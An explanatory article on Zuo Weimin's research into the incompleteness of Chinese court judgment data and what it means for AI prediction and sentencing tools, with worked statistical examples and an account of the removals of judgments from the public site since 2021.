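# Zuo Weimin on judicial data and the limits of AI in Chinese courts

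## What does Zuo Weimin argue about data and AI in Chinese courts?

Zuo Weimin is a professor of law at Sichuan University in Chengdu who studies courts empirically, by counting cases and interviewing judges. *Judicial Big Data and Big-Data-Based Legal Research in China* (Zuo and Wang, 2020) describes two earlier studies of this kind. One used 54,409 first-instance judgments to measure how often criminal defendants in Sichuan had a lawyer. The other examined the rule on excluding illegally obtained evidence and found that courts opened an inquiry in only 40–50% of the cases in which a defendant asked for one. According to interviews, one reason was that judges did not want such requests and tended to talk the parties out of them.

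Since 2018 Zuo has applied the same approach to artificial intelligence. Software meant to predict or guide court decisions has to learn from records of past decisions. Zuo argues that China's public records are very numerous but incomplete, and that they contain little about how judges reach their decisions.

### The courts' data, and how a model learns from them

China's "smart court" programme uses digital files, data analysis and AI to run courts. Chen and Li (2020), in *How Technology Will Change The Face of Chinese Justice*, call the programme ambitious and note that few other jurisdictions have tried to use technology as much. Li Ting (2023), in *人工智能时代的司法公正* ("Judicial Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), describes what the software is meant to do at each stage of a case. When a case is filed, it sorts the facts into an initial profile. During the trial, it identifies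 the points in dispute and drafts an outline for the hearing. At the end, it can draft the judgment, predict a result, suggest a sentence and warn a judge whose sentence looks unusual.

Much of the data comes from China Judgments Online, the Supreme People's Court's public website of court decisions. The court posted its first 50 judgments there in June 2013, and a rule adopted that November required all courts to publish on the site from 1 January 2014, with exceptions for such matters as state secrets and juvenile crime. According to Zuo and Wang, the site held more than 74 million documents by August 2019, making it the largest of its kind in the world. It has helped scholars and, according to Caixin Global's *Could AI Transform China's Legal System?* (2017), companies that build AI assistants for courts.

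To train a model on past theft cases, for example, a developer records some features of each case, x (the sum stolen, earlier convictions, whether the defendant confessed), and the prison sentence in months, y. A learning algorithm starts from a formula f with arbitrary weights, compares its predictions f(x) with the real sentences y, and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the total error over all the cases is about as small as possible. To predict a new defendant's sentence, the developer enters that defendant's x and computes f(x). Cases missing from the data and reasons that nobody recorded have no effect on the weights.

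### Full-sample data and large-quantity data

The earliest of these papers, "Some Thoughts on the Prospects for the Use of Legal AI in China" (title translated), appeared in Tsinghua University's law journal in 2018. Zuo's later papers cite it for its account of American tools that score a defendant's risk of reoffending, and for its complaint about what goes unrecorded in Chinese justice. Hearing transcripts are not public. Police investigation, prosecution and the court's work before and after the hearing leave no public record, so there is nothing to turn into data.

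Later that year, in *迈向大数据法律研究* ("Towards Big-Data Legal Research"), Zuo (2018) distinguished big data from "large-quantity data" (大量数据), and much of the argument depends on this distinction. A common definition gives big data four features: volume, velocity, variety and value. Zuo treats completeness, which is not among the four, as the most important feature, so true big data are "full-sample" data that cover every case in a field. Zuo classes the published judgments as large-quantity data because, by Zuo's estimate, they make up somewhere between 20% and 70% of the national total in many fields.

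This standard is strict, and probably too strict for machine learning. A random half of all theft judgments would train a sentencing model nearly as well as the full set. Missing judgments do more harm when they follow a pattern, as when courts publish one kind of theft case online but not another. Zuo more or less agrees, arguing that large-quantity data, once cleaned, can represent the whole fairly well if the researcher knows how much is missing and whether the loss is systematic. Zuo also doubts that anyone has perfect legal data, in China or elsewhere, and advises scholars to study a region or type of case where publication is close to complete. The paper is about legal scholarship, though, and is addressed to researchers who download judgments from outside the courts. A court that trains software on its own records may face different gaps.

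In the same paper, Zuo lists "structured data equals big data" among the field's misconceptions. Structured data sit in fixed fields, like a spreadsheet; unstructured data are free text, images or sound. Zuo does want more transcripts and indictments converted into usable fields. But officials process the most neatly structured figures in Chinese justice, those in the courts' work reports and statistical yearbooks, before anyone else sees them. They choose what to count and how, sometimes change the definition from one year to the next, and leave out such basic figures as the share of criminal defendants with a lawyer. Zuo classes judgments as semi-structured, because many different judges write them but all follow a prescribed format.

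Free text is closer than structured data to what happened in a case, but it is harder to compute with. Zuo gives the example of voluntary surrender, which can reduce a sentence in Chinese law. A program that searches for the legal term will miss a judgment that says the defendant's family marched the defendant to the police but doesn't use the term. Software has to interpret that description before it can fill in the field for voluntary surrender. Zuo's call to structure unstructured material is a complaint about the work this conversion takes. Zuo still prefers the unstructured source to the official table.

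### Hot words, cold practice

In *热与冷* ("Hot and Cold"), Zuo (2019) turned from scholarship to the courts. The paper starts from the puzzle that China's leaders and academics talked about legal AI more enthusiastically than anyone else, yet Chinese judges got little out of it. The situation in the United States was closer to the reverse.

Chinese officials publicly backed AI in the courts. Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, promised in 2016 to promote AI in the judiciary, and in July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan. That October the president of Shanghai's high court, Cui (2017), wrote in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative* that Shanghai's courts were advancing from "Internet+" to "AI+". Academic interest grew too. Zuo searched CNKI, the main Chinese database of scholarly papers, and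 found no more than 10 to 15 papers a year on law and AI before 2016, then 62 in 2016 and 288 in 2017. Many of them asked how the law should treat intelligent machines. One scholar proposed punishing robots, in increasing order of severity, by deleting their data, modifying their programs or permanently destroying them.

Judges in one city told Zuo that the official software for finding similar cases did not find them, and some judges in Jiangsu province said they did not use their province's system at all. *Hot and Cold* concludes that China had essentially no working legal AI that could predict judgments.

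For contrast, Zuo cites American state courts that use risk scores in bail and parole decisions, and an algorithm from two American law schools that reproduced 70.2% of the US Supreme Court's decisions between 1816 and 2015, against 66% for legal experts. Zuo also cites a contract-checking program that reviewed confidentiality agreements with 95% accuracy, against 85% for 20 experienced lawyers. The comparison makes the West look somewhat more advanced than it is, because Zuo sets these examples against the daily experience of Chinese judges, and only the risk scores were in use inside courts. The others are a research project and a commercial product. The evidence for AI's cold reception in Chinese courts is also thin, since it comes from a handful of conversations in a few places, though these were with the people for whom the software was built.

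Zuo attributes the difference in how China and the West talk about AI in courts to attitude. He says Westerners grew up with *The Terminator* and worry about rights, whereas the Chinese public tends to see AI as a useful tool and the government sees it as a way to overtake richer countries. He gives four causes for the difference in practice, only one of which is data.

China started late on legal AI. American researchers had worked on law and AI for decades and had their own association, while Chinese officials and legal scholars mostly discovered the subject after AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, began beating the best human Go players. Good engineers preferred internet firms and finance. Zuo remarks that those who ended up in legal technology often had no better option or did not mean to stay.

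Research methods are another obstacle. Chinese legal scholarship is largely interpretive and speculative, and few law professors know statistics, let alone machine learning. At a European conference on empirical legal studies, Zuo saw professors of all ages spend a full day on statistical training before the sessions began. In China, the leading law journals were still reluctant to publish empirical research. Zuo argues that legal AI will largely fail without what the paper calls a revolution in legal knowledge.

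Third, Zuo considers data, where he says China is somewhat ahead. Its courts produce more records than foreign ones, publish more of them, and are scanning decades of old paper judgments. European courts generally do not put their judgments online, and EU data protection law restricts the use of personal data. In the United States, at least 90% of felony cases end in plea bargains, and juries decide the rest without giving reasons, which leaves little for a model to learn from.

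A page later, Zuo describes the same data as defective. Developers and scholars rely too heavily on one website, which covers some kinds of case well, such as drunk driving, but not others, such as official corruption and suits against the government. Zuo calls this shortfall "structural". A judgment also contains only a small part of the information behind a decision, because the judges' discussions and internal reports stay unpublished, and the reasons it gives may not be the real ones.

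Both claims can be true, because the advantage is in the quantity and openness of the data, while the defects are in its coverage and content. Zuo's own foreign examples suggest that coverage and content matter more for prediction than quantity. Zuo explains that American forecasters concentrated on the Supreme Court because it keeps a full record of its hearings, which many state courts do not. Contract software did well because contracts follow templates. Neither success depended on an enormous number of documents. The Supreme Court algorithm covered about 28,000 decisions over two centuries, whereas China Judgments Online, by Zuo and Wang's totals, grew by roughly 58,000 documents a day between August 2017 and August 2019.

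The last cause is the technology. Zuo sees AI as essentially a prediction model that algorithms build from data, and he places it with statistics rather than science fiction. Most products on the Chinese market were general-purpose tools that nobody had adapted to law. Developers who tried to build for law often relied on knowledge graphs, which are maps of concepts and the links between them (for example, theft, the sum stolen and the sentencing range). Experts drew these maps by hand from the top down, and attempts to generate them automatically from case texts had made no real progress. The technical part of the diagnosis has aged fastest, because current language models read free text far better than anything available in 2019.

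At the end of the paper, Zuo traces the root of the problem to research thinking, practical ability, money and technical support, but does not list data. A few lines later, Zuo describes court data as a reason for hope, because it could in time let China overtake the West in more areas of legal AI. Missing data is therefore only part of Zuo's explanation for what holds back AI in Chinese courts.

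### From missing data to the wrong kind of model

In their 2020 English article, Zuo and Wang Chanyuan, then a doctoral student at Sichuan University, are more hopeful about using the available data. They still call the problem of missing judgments "fairly serious", but they describe the published judgments as perhaps the "big data in reality" and propose repairs. One is post-stratification, which pollsters used to forecast the 2012 US presidential election from a survey of Xbox players, 93% of them men. The pollsters divided the players into groups and weighted each group to match its share of the electorate. This method works if the people who answered resemble the others in their group. Applied to judgments, it requires published cases to resemble unpublished ones of the same type, and it can't correct for a type with no published cases.

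Zuo also changed his definition of big data. In 2018 his main test was whether the data were complete. Two years later he and Wang wrote that size alone does not make a big-data study, and that the methods must suit the data. They blamed the weakness of Chinese research on flawed data, and equally on the technical skill the work requires and scholars' lack of theoretical ambition.

The title of another 2020 article, "From Generalization to Specialization", echoes the complaint about general-purpose tools. In 2021 Zuo asked in print whether the age of the AI judge would come. According to Li Ting, Zuo answered that Chinese judicial AI was still in a "weak form", absent from the important steps of decision-making and without a substantive role in sentencing. In Li's account, this was because developers built on knowledge graphs and made little use of quantitative study of real cases, so their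 models followed the rules rather than what judges do. Zuo called the result a "trained" AI judge rather than one of practical reason. "Trained" here seems to mean drilled, since a model trained statistically on actual decisions is closer to what Zuo wanted. Putting more judgments online would not fix this unless developers also changed how they build their models.

Practice has changed since then. Guo and Yang (2025), in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China’s Criminal Justice System*, list sentencing support among the areas that AI has entered. The official position is still that AI assists the people who make the decisions. Liu Guixiang, a judge of the Supreme People's Court, repeated this in September 2025, according to Yoo (2025), in *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*.

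All of Zuo's papers discussed here also predate the large language models that courts have begun to use, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied a court in Shenzhen where the judge first decides the case, the model then writes reasons for that decision, and the judge revises them. The court does not use the model to predict outcomes, the task for which Zuo thought the published record least adequate.

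## Which court decisions are missing, and how can the gaps mislead a model?

Zuo measures how much of the record is missing by comparing the number of documents courts put online with the number of cases they close. His national figures come from Ma Chao and colleagues, who made this comparison for 2014 and 2015. In Zuo and Wang's report of these figures, the published share ranged from 15.17% in Tibet to 78.14% in Shaanxi. The Supreme People's Court published 46.13% of its own cases, about the same as the national average.

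Zuo made the same calculation for Sichuan. Its courts closed 3,865,125 cases in 2012–2016 and put 1,134,249 documents from those years online, a published share of about 29%. For 2017 and 2018, Zuo and Wang give 1.43 million documents and 2.16 million closed cases, or about 66%.

Publication probably improved less than these two figures suggest. Courts had no duty to use the site before January 2014, but the first figure includes 1.42 million cases that Sichuan closed in 2012 and 2013. If nearly all the documents date from 2014 or later, excluding those two years raises the share to about 46%, in line with the national average.

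Neither figure measures the share of trials that an outsider can read about. The totals for 2012–2016 include enforcement cases, in which a court makes the losing side pay what it owes. The site carries enforcement rulings too, but they don't help predict a sentence. One case can also produce several documents, because courts upload decisions and notices as well as judgments. A case with one judgment and two procedural rulings can add three to the count of documents but only one to the count of cases, so a share of 66% could mean that well under 66 cases in 100 are online.

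*Missing Cases in China's Courts* (Wu and Yang, 2026) estimates the total number of cases in a way that avoids most of these problems. Each division of a Chinese court numbers its cases in order, so the researchers can estimate the total from the numbers on the published cases. Statisticians used the same method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks. If k cases are online and the highest case number is m, the standard estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1. If a court has 60 criminal judgments online and the highest is numbered 119, the estimate is 119 + 119/60 − 1, or about 120 cases, so about half are public. Wu and Yang checked their estimates against 110 known totals and found a median error of 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative cases.

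By this measure, courts published about 68% of criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases and 40% of civil cases between 2013 and 2018. These figures support Zuo's general claim and his remark that criminal cases are better covered than civil ones. They fit less well with his complaint about administrative cases, which are mostly suits against the government, because courts published a larger share of those than of civil cases.

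### "Systematic" and "random" bias

Zuo and Wang divide the missing documents into two groups. Documents that the rules exempt from online publication cause what they call systematic bias. They think juvenile cases are the largest exempt group in criminal justice, because young offenders make up roughly 5–10% of all offenders. Random bias comes from documents that could be online but aren't, because an appeal is pending, the court is behind with its work, or the staff never uploaded them.

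"Random" is an unfortunate word for this second group. In statistics, a loss is random when every case has the same chance of going missing. A clerk who forgets one judgment in five, whatever it says, comes close to that, but a court that holds back judgments because of their subject does not. Subject is probably why official corruption cases are poorly covered, a gap Zuo pointed out in 2019. No exemption covers corruption as such, so many of the missing corruption judgments would count as "random" in the scheme that Zuo and Wang proposed a year later. Zuo's earlier word for the shortfall, "structural", is more accurate, and he warned at the time that it could systematically skew a model.

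Outsiders also can't easily tell which group a missing judgment belongs to. *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (Liebman, Stern and colleagues, 2023) explains that the rules let a court withhold any case it considers "not suitable for publication". The court is then supposed to post the case number and its reason, but the researchers found only one provincial high court, in Jilin, that consistently did so. Courts have also erred by putting tens of thousands of divorce cases online, although such cases are exempt from publication.

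Zuo gives divorce as an example. Most couples settle through mediation, and courts do not usually publish mediation documents. The divorce rulings that researchers can download therefore come mostly from cases a judge had to decide. A model trained on them would learn how courts treat couples who could not agree, but it might be used to advise couples who can.

Zuo found that some courts cut whole passages from judgments before publishing them, not just the parties' personal details. An incomplete judgment can be worse than a missing one. If the court has cut the passage on the defendant's voluntary surrender, software will probably record that there was no surrender, and the model will treat a lenient sentence as normal for a defendant who did not surrender. Wu and Yang count a case as available when the site shows any record of it, even without the full text, so the shares they report are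 upper limits on what a model could read.

### How a gap changes a prediction

Suppose a court closes 100 cases of one crime. The defendant goes to prison in 60 of them and receives a suspended sentence in the other 40. The court publishes 80% of the prison cases and 30% of the suspended sentences, so 48 + 12 = 60 judgments appear online. Prison accounts for 48 of those 60, or 80%. A model trained on these judgments will estimate the average defendant's chance of prison at about 80%, when it is 60%. With 10,000 cases and the same publication rates, the model would still estimate about 80%, but with more confidence.

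In general, the share of prison sentences that a model sees is

P(prison | published) = P(published | prison) × P(prison) / P(published),

which here is 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 0.8. The visible share equals the true one only if courts publish prison cases at the same rate as all cases.

Weighting can correct for the missing cases. Each published case counts as one divided by its chance of publication, so it also represents similar unpublished cases. A prison case counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 cases and a suspended sentence as 1/0.3, or about 3.33. The 48 prison cases become 60 and the 12 suspended sentences become 40, which restores the true 60% share of prison sentences.

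This works because the example supplies the publication rate for each outcome. A developer who knows only that 60 of 100 cases are online has to give every case the same weight, 100/60. The 48 prison sentences and 12 suspended sentences then become 80 and 20, so prison still makes up 80%. Zuo's figures, like those of Wu and Yang, give shares by place, year or type of case, but never by the sentence imposed. They show that a lot is missing, but not which way a sentencing model will err. Guessing the rates wrongly also distorts the estimate. If the developer believes that courts publish 40% of suspended sentences, the estimated share of prison sentences is 67%.

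Weighting can't help if the court publishes no suspended sentences at all, because there are none to multiply. The published ones may also differ from the unpublished ones. For example, the 12 published suspended sentences may all have gone to defendants who repaid their victims, while many of the 28 unpublished ones went to defendants with powerful friends. Weighting would still produce the right total of 40, but the model would overestimate how reliably repayment earns a suspended sentence.

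Some gaps are fairly harmless. If courts publish few corruption judgments and many theft judgments, but publish prison and suspended sentences at the same rate within each crime, a model that is given the crime can still predict sentences correctly for both crimes, though it will have fewer corruption cases to learn from. Zuo's point about low coverage of corruption and administrative cases is therefore a serious objection to a model for those cases and to any figure for the courts as a whole, but a weak objection to a model for theft.

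### Three repairs

Zuo and Wang's first remedy is post-stratification, a method pollsters use to weight each group up to its known size. In the example, weighting by court would restore the 60% figure if suspended sentences were missing only because they came mostly from courts that publish little. It would fail if every court were more likely to publish prison sentences than suspended ones.

Their second repair is to combine sources. For the Sichuan study of how often defendants had lawyers, Zuo and colleagues found statistics on the cases that were not online and averaged the two groups in proportion to their size. In the invented example, 60% of cases are public and 80% of those end in prison. If court statistics showed that 30% of the unpublished cases ended in prison, the overall share would be 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. This is probably the most dependable of the three repairs, because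 it uses evidence about the missing cases instead of assuming that they resemble the others. But it only corrects an average, and a model has to learn from individual cases. A statistic about the unpublished cases doesn't include what the defendants did or the reasons for their sentences.

The third approach is to look for places where publication is nearly complete. Zuo thinks it more realistic to gather data from several representative regions than to wait for a full national record, but the regions with the fullest records may not be representative. According to Wu and Yang, many coastal provinces publish a larger share of their decisions than western regions, and Xinjiang and Tibet publish much less. A model trained where the record is good would mostly learn how courts in richer places decide cases, and nobody could use the public record to check how well it worked in Tibet.

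Legal researchers rarely report how complete their samples of judgments are. In *法学研究中裁判文书运用的方法论检讨* ("A Methodological Review of the Use of Judgments in Legal Research"), He Ting (2022) examined criminal-law articles that leading Chinese journals published from 2014 to 2019. Of the 124 articles that took numbers from a set of judgments, nine stated what share of all such judgments their sample covered. Of the 47 articles that relied most heavily on judgments, 20 claimed that their findings held beyond the sample, and one said that this needed testing.

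To show what can go wrong, He Ting cites a study that searched for the phrase "illegal evidence" and analysed 1,459 cases. It concluded that courts looked into the great majority of requests to exclude such evidence, and that about a tenth succeeded. But Zuo's fieldwork inside the courts at about the same time found that defendants seldom made such requests and judges hardly ever excluded evidence.

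He Ting also notes that courts sometimes rush to upload decisions at the end of a quarter or a year, so the sample depends on the date of the search. Only 40 of the 142 articles that drew on online databases gave that date. The date has since become much more important, because documents now also disappear from the site.

### Removals and falling uploads since 2020

In 2021 the site had more than 117 million judgments, and about 11 million went offline within three months, according to the South China Morning Post's *Millions of court rulings removed from official Chinese database*. The missing judgments included every death-penalty verdict of the Supreme People's Court. The online magazine ChinaFile reported that the removal was part of a "migration" and that some cases may have returned.

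Most of the posted decisions probably stayed on the site or returned to it. Liebman and colleagues searched the site in August 2020 and again in July 2021 for cases decided from 2013 to 2018, and the total had fallen by only 0.8%. The lasting loss was concentrated in criminal law, where 633,153 cases, about 9%, had disappeared. Administrative cases fell by 5%, and civil cases rose slightly.

The researchers had kept a copy of the court decisions that were public before September 2018, so they could see which crimes the missing decisions concerned. The table shows some of the trial judgments from 2015.

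| Crime | In the researchers' copy | Online in July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking quarrels and causing trouble | 23,044 | 0 |
| Illegal business activities | 4,603 | 1 |
| Extortion | 4,152 | 0 |
| Deceit through impersonation | 621 | 4 |
| Counterfeiting registered trademarks | 1,063 | 598 |

"Picking quarrels" is a loosely defined offence that the authorities sometimes use against peaceful dissidents, which may explain why its cases were removed, but most of the deleted cases were routine. Liebman and colleagues think that a few sensitive cases led officials to take down the whole category, for reasons ranging from concern for the courts' image to fear of copycat crimes. Whatever the reason, a system trained on the site in late 2021 would have had no extortion cases from 2015.

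Some removals were local. Guangdong took down all 84 of its trial judgments for trafficking women or children, while Henan kept its cases online. A regional sample that was nearly complete when Zuo recommended the method may no longer be.

A rise in the total number of cases can obscure a fall in trial judgments. By July 2022 the number of criminal cases from 2013–2018 on the site had risen again by 2.6%, because of added appeals and decisions on reducing prisoners' sentences, but the number of trial judgments had continued to fall slightly.

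Meanwhile, the courts were posting far fewer new decisions. In October 2023 the site held 1,484,669 criminal cases decided in 2019 and 177,350 decided in 2022. Between the same two years, the number of civil cases fell from 14.4 million to 4.9 million, and administrative cases from 556,353 to 854. Zuo's complaint about administrative cases was debatable when he made it in 2019, but the site had very few from 2022 to train a model on. According to a calculation in the South China Morning Post, the courts published 75.87% of criminal judgments in 2018 and 8.32% in 2022.

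A model trained on the whole site would learn mostly from older decisions. Of the criminal cases from 2013–2022 that were online in October 2023, about 8% came from 2021 and 2022. If judges had become more lenient in 2021, the model's predictions would barely reflect the change.

### The courts' reasons, and the two new databases

The Supreme People's Court has defended publishing less. According to the newsletter Pekingnology, it argues that making judgments public is not the same as posting them on the internet, that procedural law does not require a single national website, and that most countries publish only on individual courts' sites. Liebman and colleagues agree that no outside rule obliged the courts to put their decisions online, but the court's own 2016 regulation required them to post every decision that wasn't exempt. Chinese commentators have offered other reasons, including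 privacy, harm to businesses, and the data-security and personal-information laws that took effect in 2021. One litigant reportedly lost a job offer after the employer looked up the case.

Critics include several law professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Pekingnology's *He Haibo says China's online publication of judgments must NOT regress*, one of them calls for repairing the system within its present framework. Privacy is a fair reason to remove names or withhold some family cases, but it does not easily explain why published decisions in suits against the government have nearly disappeared.

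The argument became public in December 2023 with a leaked notice. According to Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments*, the notice required courts to upload all their judgments to an internal database, the National Court Judgment Documents Database. Only court staff can use it. At about the same time, the Supreme People's Court announced a public database, the People's Courts Case Database, which holds a much smaller set of edited cases meant to guide judges.

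If courts follow the instruction, the internal database should be much better for prediction than the public library. It should contain nearly all the judgments that outsiders can't see, so a court that trains its own software on it would avoid much of the problem described here. The public library may help a judge find a good precedent, but it is a poor guide to what courts usually do because editors chose its cases as models to follow.

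So far the internal database has not replaced China Judgments Online, though many observers feared it would. Wu and Yang report that uploads have partly recovered since 2024. An automated summary attached to Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026) puts yearly uploads at 19.2 million in 2020, 10.4 million in 2022 and 5.1 million in 2023. It gives a total of 160 million documents on 7 January 2026, and Wu and Yang report more than 166 million by July. That increase implies roughly 12 million uploads a year, more than twice the 2023 figure but well below that of 2020.

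Caixin found that courts in several regions had been replacing judges' names with "XXX" and hiding case numbers in the new uploads, until the Supreme People's Court ordered them to stop in January 2026. Without case numbers, researchers cannot link a trial to its appeal or use the serial-number method to estimate how many cases are missing. Wu and Yang's estimates end in 2022, and they do not yet know whether the recovery extends to all regions and case types.

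## What do judgments and case files fail to tell a machine?

Even if the courts put every judgment online, a developer would still lack much of the information behind each decision. Some of it never leaves the court, or nobody writes it down. Other facts are in the published text, but software struggles to turn them into usable fields, and better software can help only with these.

### From the police station to the judgment

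Suppose police arrest a man for breaking his neighbour's arm in a fight. A witness tells them that the neighbour threw the first punch, then withdraws the statement. The man confesses, and prosecutors charge him with intentional injury. Before sentencing, the judges learn that the neighbour's family will complain to higher authorities if the sentence is light. The judgment describes the injury, lists the evidence, mentions the confession and imposes 14 months in prison. It omits the withdrawn statement and the family's threat.

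The table follows such a case through the public record, as Zuo described it in 2018 and Zuo and Wang in 2020.

| Stage | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|
| Police investigation | Nothing |
| Prosecution | A small and patchy selection of prosecutors' documents; incomplete figures on arrests and charges |
| Pre-trial meeting | Nothing |
| Hearing | Video of some trials, but no transcript |
| Judges' discussions and internal report | Nothing |
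| Decision | The judgment, if the court publishes it |
| Enforcement | The names of people who have not complied with court orders |

Zuo thinks much of the information about a case is lost between the hearing and the judgment. A panel of judges discusses the case, and if it is difficult, the adjudication committee, a body of senior judges in the same court, may discuss it again. A judge also writes an internal trial report. *Hot and Cold* suggests that these discussions and reports "perhaps" contain the information that decided the case. The published judgment often shows only the surface, and outsiders cannot know how many political and social considerations lie behind it.

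The "perhaps" is justified because Zuo does not compare any judgment with the internal papers from the same case. He also says judges write the trial report after the decision, so the report may be a justification too, though for a different reader. A year earlier, Zuo wrote that judges often leave little written record of the discussions in which they settle a case. If so, even a court with full access to its own files would lack some of the reasons for its decisions.

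Other accounts make the claim plausible. China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, describes how court presidents and division heads could shape a judgment without hearing the case. They relied on written documents or what others told them, and the judge who signed the judgment took the blame for any error. The Supreme People's Court set out to reform this practice in 2014, but court leaders still have a formal role in some cases. Finder and Papagianneas explain on the Supreme People's Court Monitor blog that a 2021 guideline covers "four types of cases", all politically or socially sensitive, that need special handling and the involvement of court leaders.

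### What an unrecorded reason does to a model

Suppose 100 men inflict the same injury and all confess. The judges impose 14 months in the 50 cases where the victim's family threatens to complain and 10 months in the other 50, but no judgment mentions the threats. A model that minimises its squared error will predict the average, 12 months, for everyone, and will be wrong by two months each time, even if it is trained on a million more judgments of the same kind.

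The result changes if the judgments record something that tends to accompany the threats. Suppose 40 of the 50 defendants whose victims' families threatened to complain had paid no compensation, compared with 10 of the other 50. The average sentence for those who did not pay is (40 × 14 + 10 × 10) / 50 = 13.2 months. For those who paid, it is (10 × 14 + 40 × 10) / 50 = 10.8 months. The model's predictions improve, but it now adds 2.4 months for failing to pay, although the judges in this example gave payment no weight. If a judge follows the model's suggestion in a case without a threat, a defendant who could not pay will get a longer sentence for no good reason.

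A model can predict decisions fairly well without the real reasons for them, as long as the recorded facts are correlated with those reasons. Large sets of judgments can also reveal influences that no judge wrote down. Bai Jianjun, a law professor at Peking University, compared convictions with acquittals in 320,000 criminal judgments in *司法潜见对定罪过程的影响* ("The Influence of Judicial Preconceptions on Conviction"). The verdict depended both on whether the basic facts met the legal definition of the crime and on expectations that judges had formed beforehand, for example because prosecutors had already screened the cases or the defence was much weaker than the prosecution.

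### Thin reasons

Chinese lawyers were complaining about the reasoning in judgments long before anyone wanted to train software on judgments. Su Li (2001), in *判决书的背后* ("Behind the Judgment"), largely accepted the criticism that judgments were formulaic and their reasons too brief, sometimes with no legal argument. He put more weight on the incentives that courts gave judges than on the judges' limited ability, which many scholars blamed. Lei Xiaozheng (2015) writes in *刑事裁判文书说理的困境与出路* ("Difficulties and Solutions in the Reasoning of Criminal Judgments") that the problems were especially clear in death-penalty cases, where one would expect judges to take the most care.

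*Chinese Judges Learning How to Write Reasons for Judgment*, a 2019 China Justice Observer article, describes many judgments of two or three pages. They consist mostly of excerpts from the parties' pleadings and a list of evidence, followed by one paragraph summing up the issues and a conclusion. Some judges copied judgments from similar cases and changed little except the names and the sums of money. This is a practitioner's impression, not a count. According to the article, many judges thought that the more they wrote, the more mistakes the parties and the appeal court could find. A judge who wrote a short judgment may therefore have had good reasons and chosen to leave them out.

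Court management did little to discourage this. *The Predicament and Outlet of the Criminal Judgment* (2017), an article on the institutional causes, found that court reviews rewarded good judgments but did not penalise errors.

In June 2018 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance telling judges to explain their decisions more fully, including why they rejected evidence and which law they applied, as Cao (2018) reported in *Top court directs judges nationwide to improve quality of written verdicts*. It called for fuller reasons in death-penalty cases, appeals, retrials, complex cases and new kinds of dispute. According to China Justice Observer, the court also planned to select good judgments as models and publicly criticise poor ones, but overworked judges were unlikely to have time to write more.

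The guidance seems not to have changed ordinary criminal cases much. Zuo (2023), in *拼图抑或印证* ("Jigsaw or Corroboration"), used judgments to study how criminal judges establish facts. Judges mostly set out little or no proof, and went into detail only in the very few cases where someone disputed the evidence. In undisputed cases they usually assembled the evidence like a jigsaw, checking that it covered every element of the crime. In some disputed cases they also checked whether separate pieces of evidence corroborated each other.

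A judgment in an undisputed case can reasonably give brief reasons. Wang Xinqing (2017), in *A Study on Distinguishing between Formal and Simplified Versions of Criminal Judgement Documents*, complained that judgments were too alike, with too little reasoning in difficult cases and a ritual list of reasons still required in simple ones. The lack of reasoning is worst for developers in difficult cases, where a judge would most want advice.

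In a review of criminal-law research, He Ting concludes that judgments contain fairly good information about sentences but little about process. Of the articles on sentencing, 18 of 37 relied heavily on judgments, compared with 7 of 216 on conviction and 9 of 102 on criminal procedure. Zuo's complaint about missing information therefore applies more strongly to software that assesses evidence or predicts guilt than to software that suggests a sentence.

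### Are American records any better?

Zuo fairly points out that American plea bargains and jury verdicts come without reasons, so a Chinese judgment with one paragraph of reasoning gives a machine more to learn from than a jury's "guilty".

But he goes too far in suggesting that nobody can track or use data from plea bargains. A plea bargain still leaves a charge and a sentence, and researchers can find out whether police later arrested the defendant again. Zuo himself cites an American study that used ten years of records from the New Orleans prosecutor's office, covering 145,000 defendants, to predict reoffending. Its model did not require the reasons behind any decision. Missing reasons are a much bigger problem for software that is supposed to decide as a judge would.

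The contrast with China has probably narrowed as well. China's 2018 criminal procedure law introduced leniency for defendants who admit guilt and accept punishment. In 2019, the Supreme People's Court and four other national bodies issued guidance promoting it, partly as a way to save court resources. Such defendants have less reason to dispute the evidence, and Zuo found that judges set out the least proof in undisputed cases.

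### Getting facts out of the text

Software also has to find the facts that a judgment does contain. Researchers who download judgments in bulk get unlabeled plain text, and some of the documents are duplicates or blank. If a judgment appears twice, a model will give that case double weight. Zuo and Wang describe several ways to clean such data. The easiest is to delete records with missing values, but this shrinks the sample. Another is to fill each gap with the average value, but this can make an unusual case look ordinary.

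The next step is to turn the text into fields. For years the main tool was the regular expression, a rule that matches a fixed pattern of characters. A rule can find the phrase "defence lawyer" and copy the name that follows. Zuo considers this method very accurate when judges use standard wording, as they do for the number and identity of defence lawyers. It works badly for facts such as voluntary surrender, because a programmer cannot list every phrase a judge might use.

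Natural language processing, software that analyses the meaning of ordinary text, deals with this better, but legal scholars rarely used it at the time. In He Ting's review, three of the 47 articles that relied most heavily on judgments used it or another form of automatic extraction. Zuo and Wang wrote in 2020 that researchers still had no effective technique for extracting the parties' claims, the evidence or the court's reasoning, and that they counted these by hand.

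Some difficulties are about definitions. Zuo and Wang cite a study of whether workers won their labour disputes, in which the researchers identified five possible results and counted four as wins. Even if a program could read the text perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether a worker who receives a tenth of the sum claimed has "won".

Old paper files add another source of error. The courts' PDF scans are only pictures until software recognises the characters. At a meeting to assess research bids, Zuo heard from one project that recognition accuracy could rise above 80%. He does not explain what the percentage measures. If it means 80% of characters and the errors are independent, the chance of reading a ten-character phrase correctly is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 99% accuracy, the chance is about 90%, but a single wrong digit in the sum stolen could still put a defendant in a different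 sentencing range.

The regular format of Chinese judgments makes some of this work easier. Song, in *Annotating English Judgments for AI*, reports on a workshop where researchers from Tsinghua University and Oxford compared how they labelled the facts, reasoning and verdict in court judgments. The Tsinghua team had labelled many more judgments in a fairly short time. Chinese judgments normally set out, in order, the procedural history, the parties' arguments and evidence, the court's findings of fact, its reasoning and its ruling. English judges choose their own format, and Lord Denning began one judgment by mentioning that it was bluebell time in Kent.

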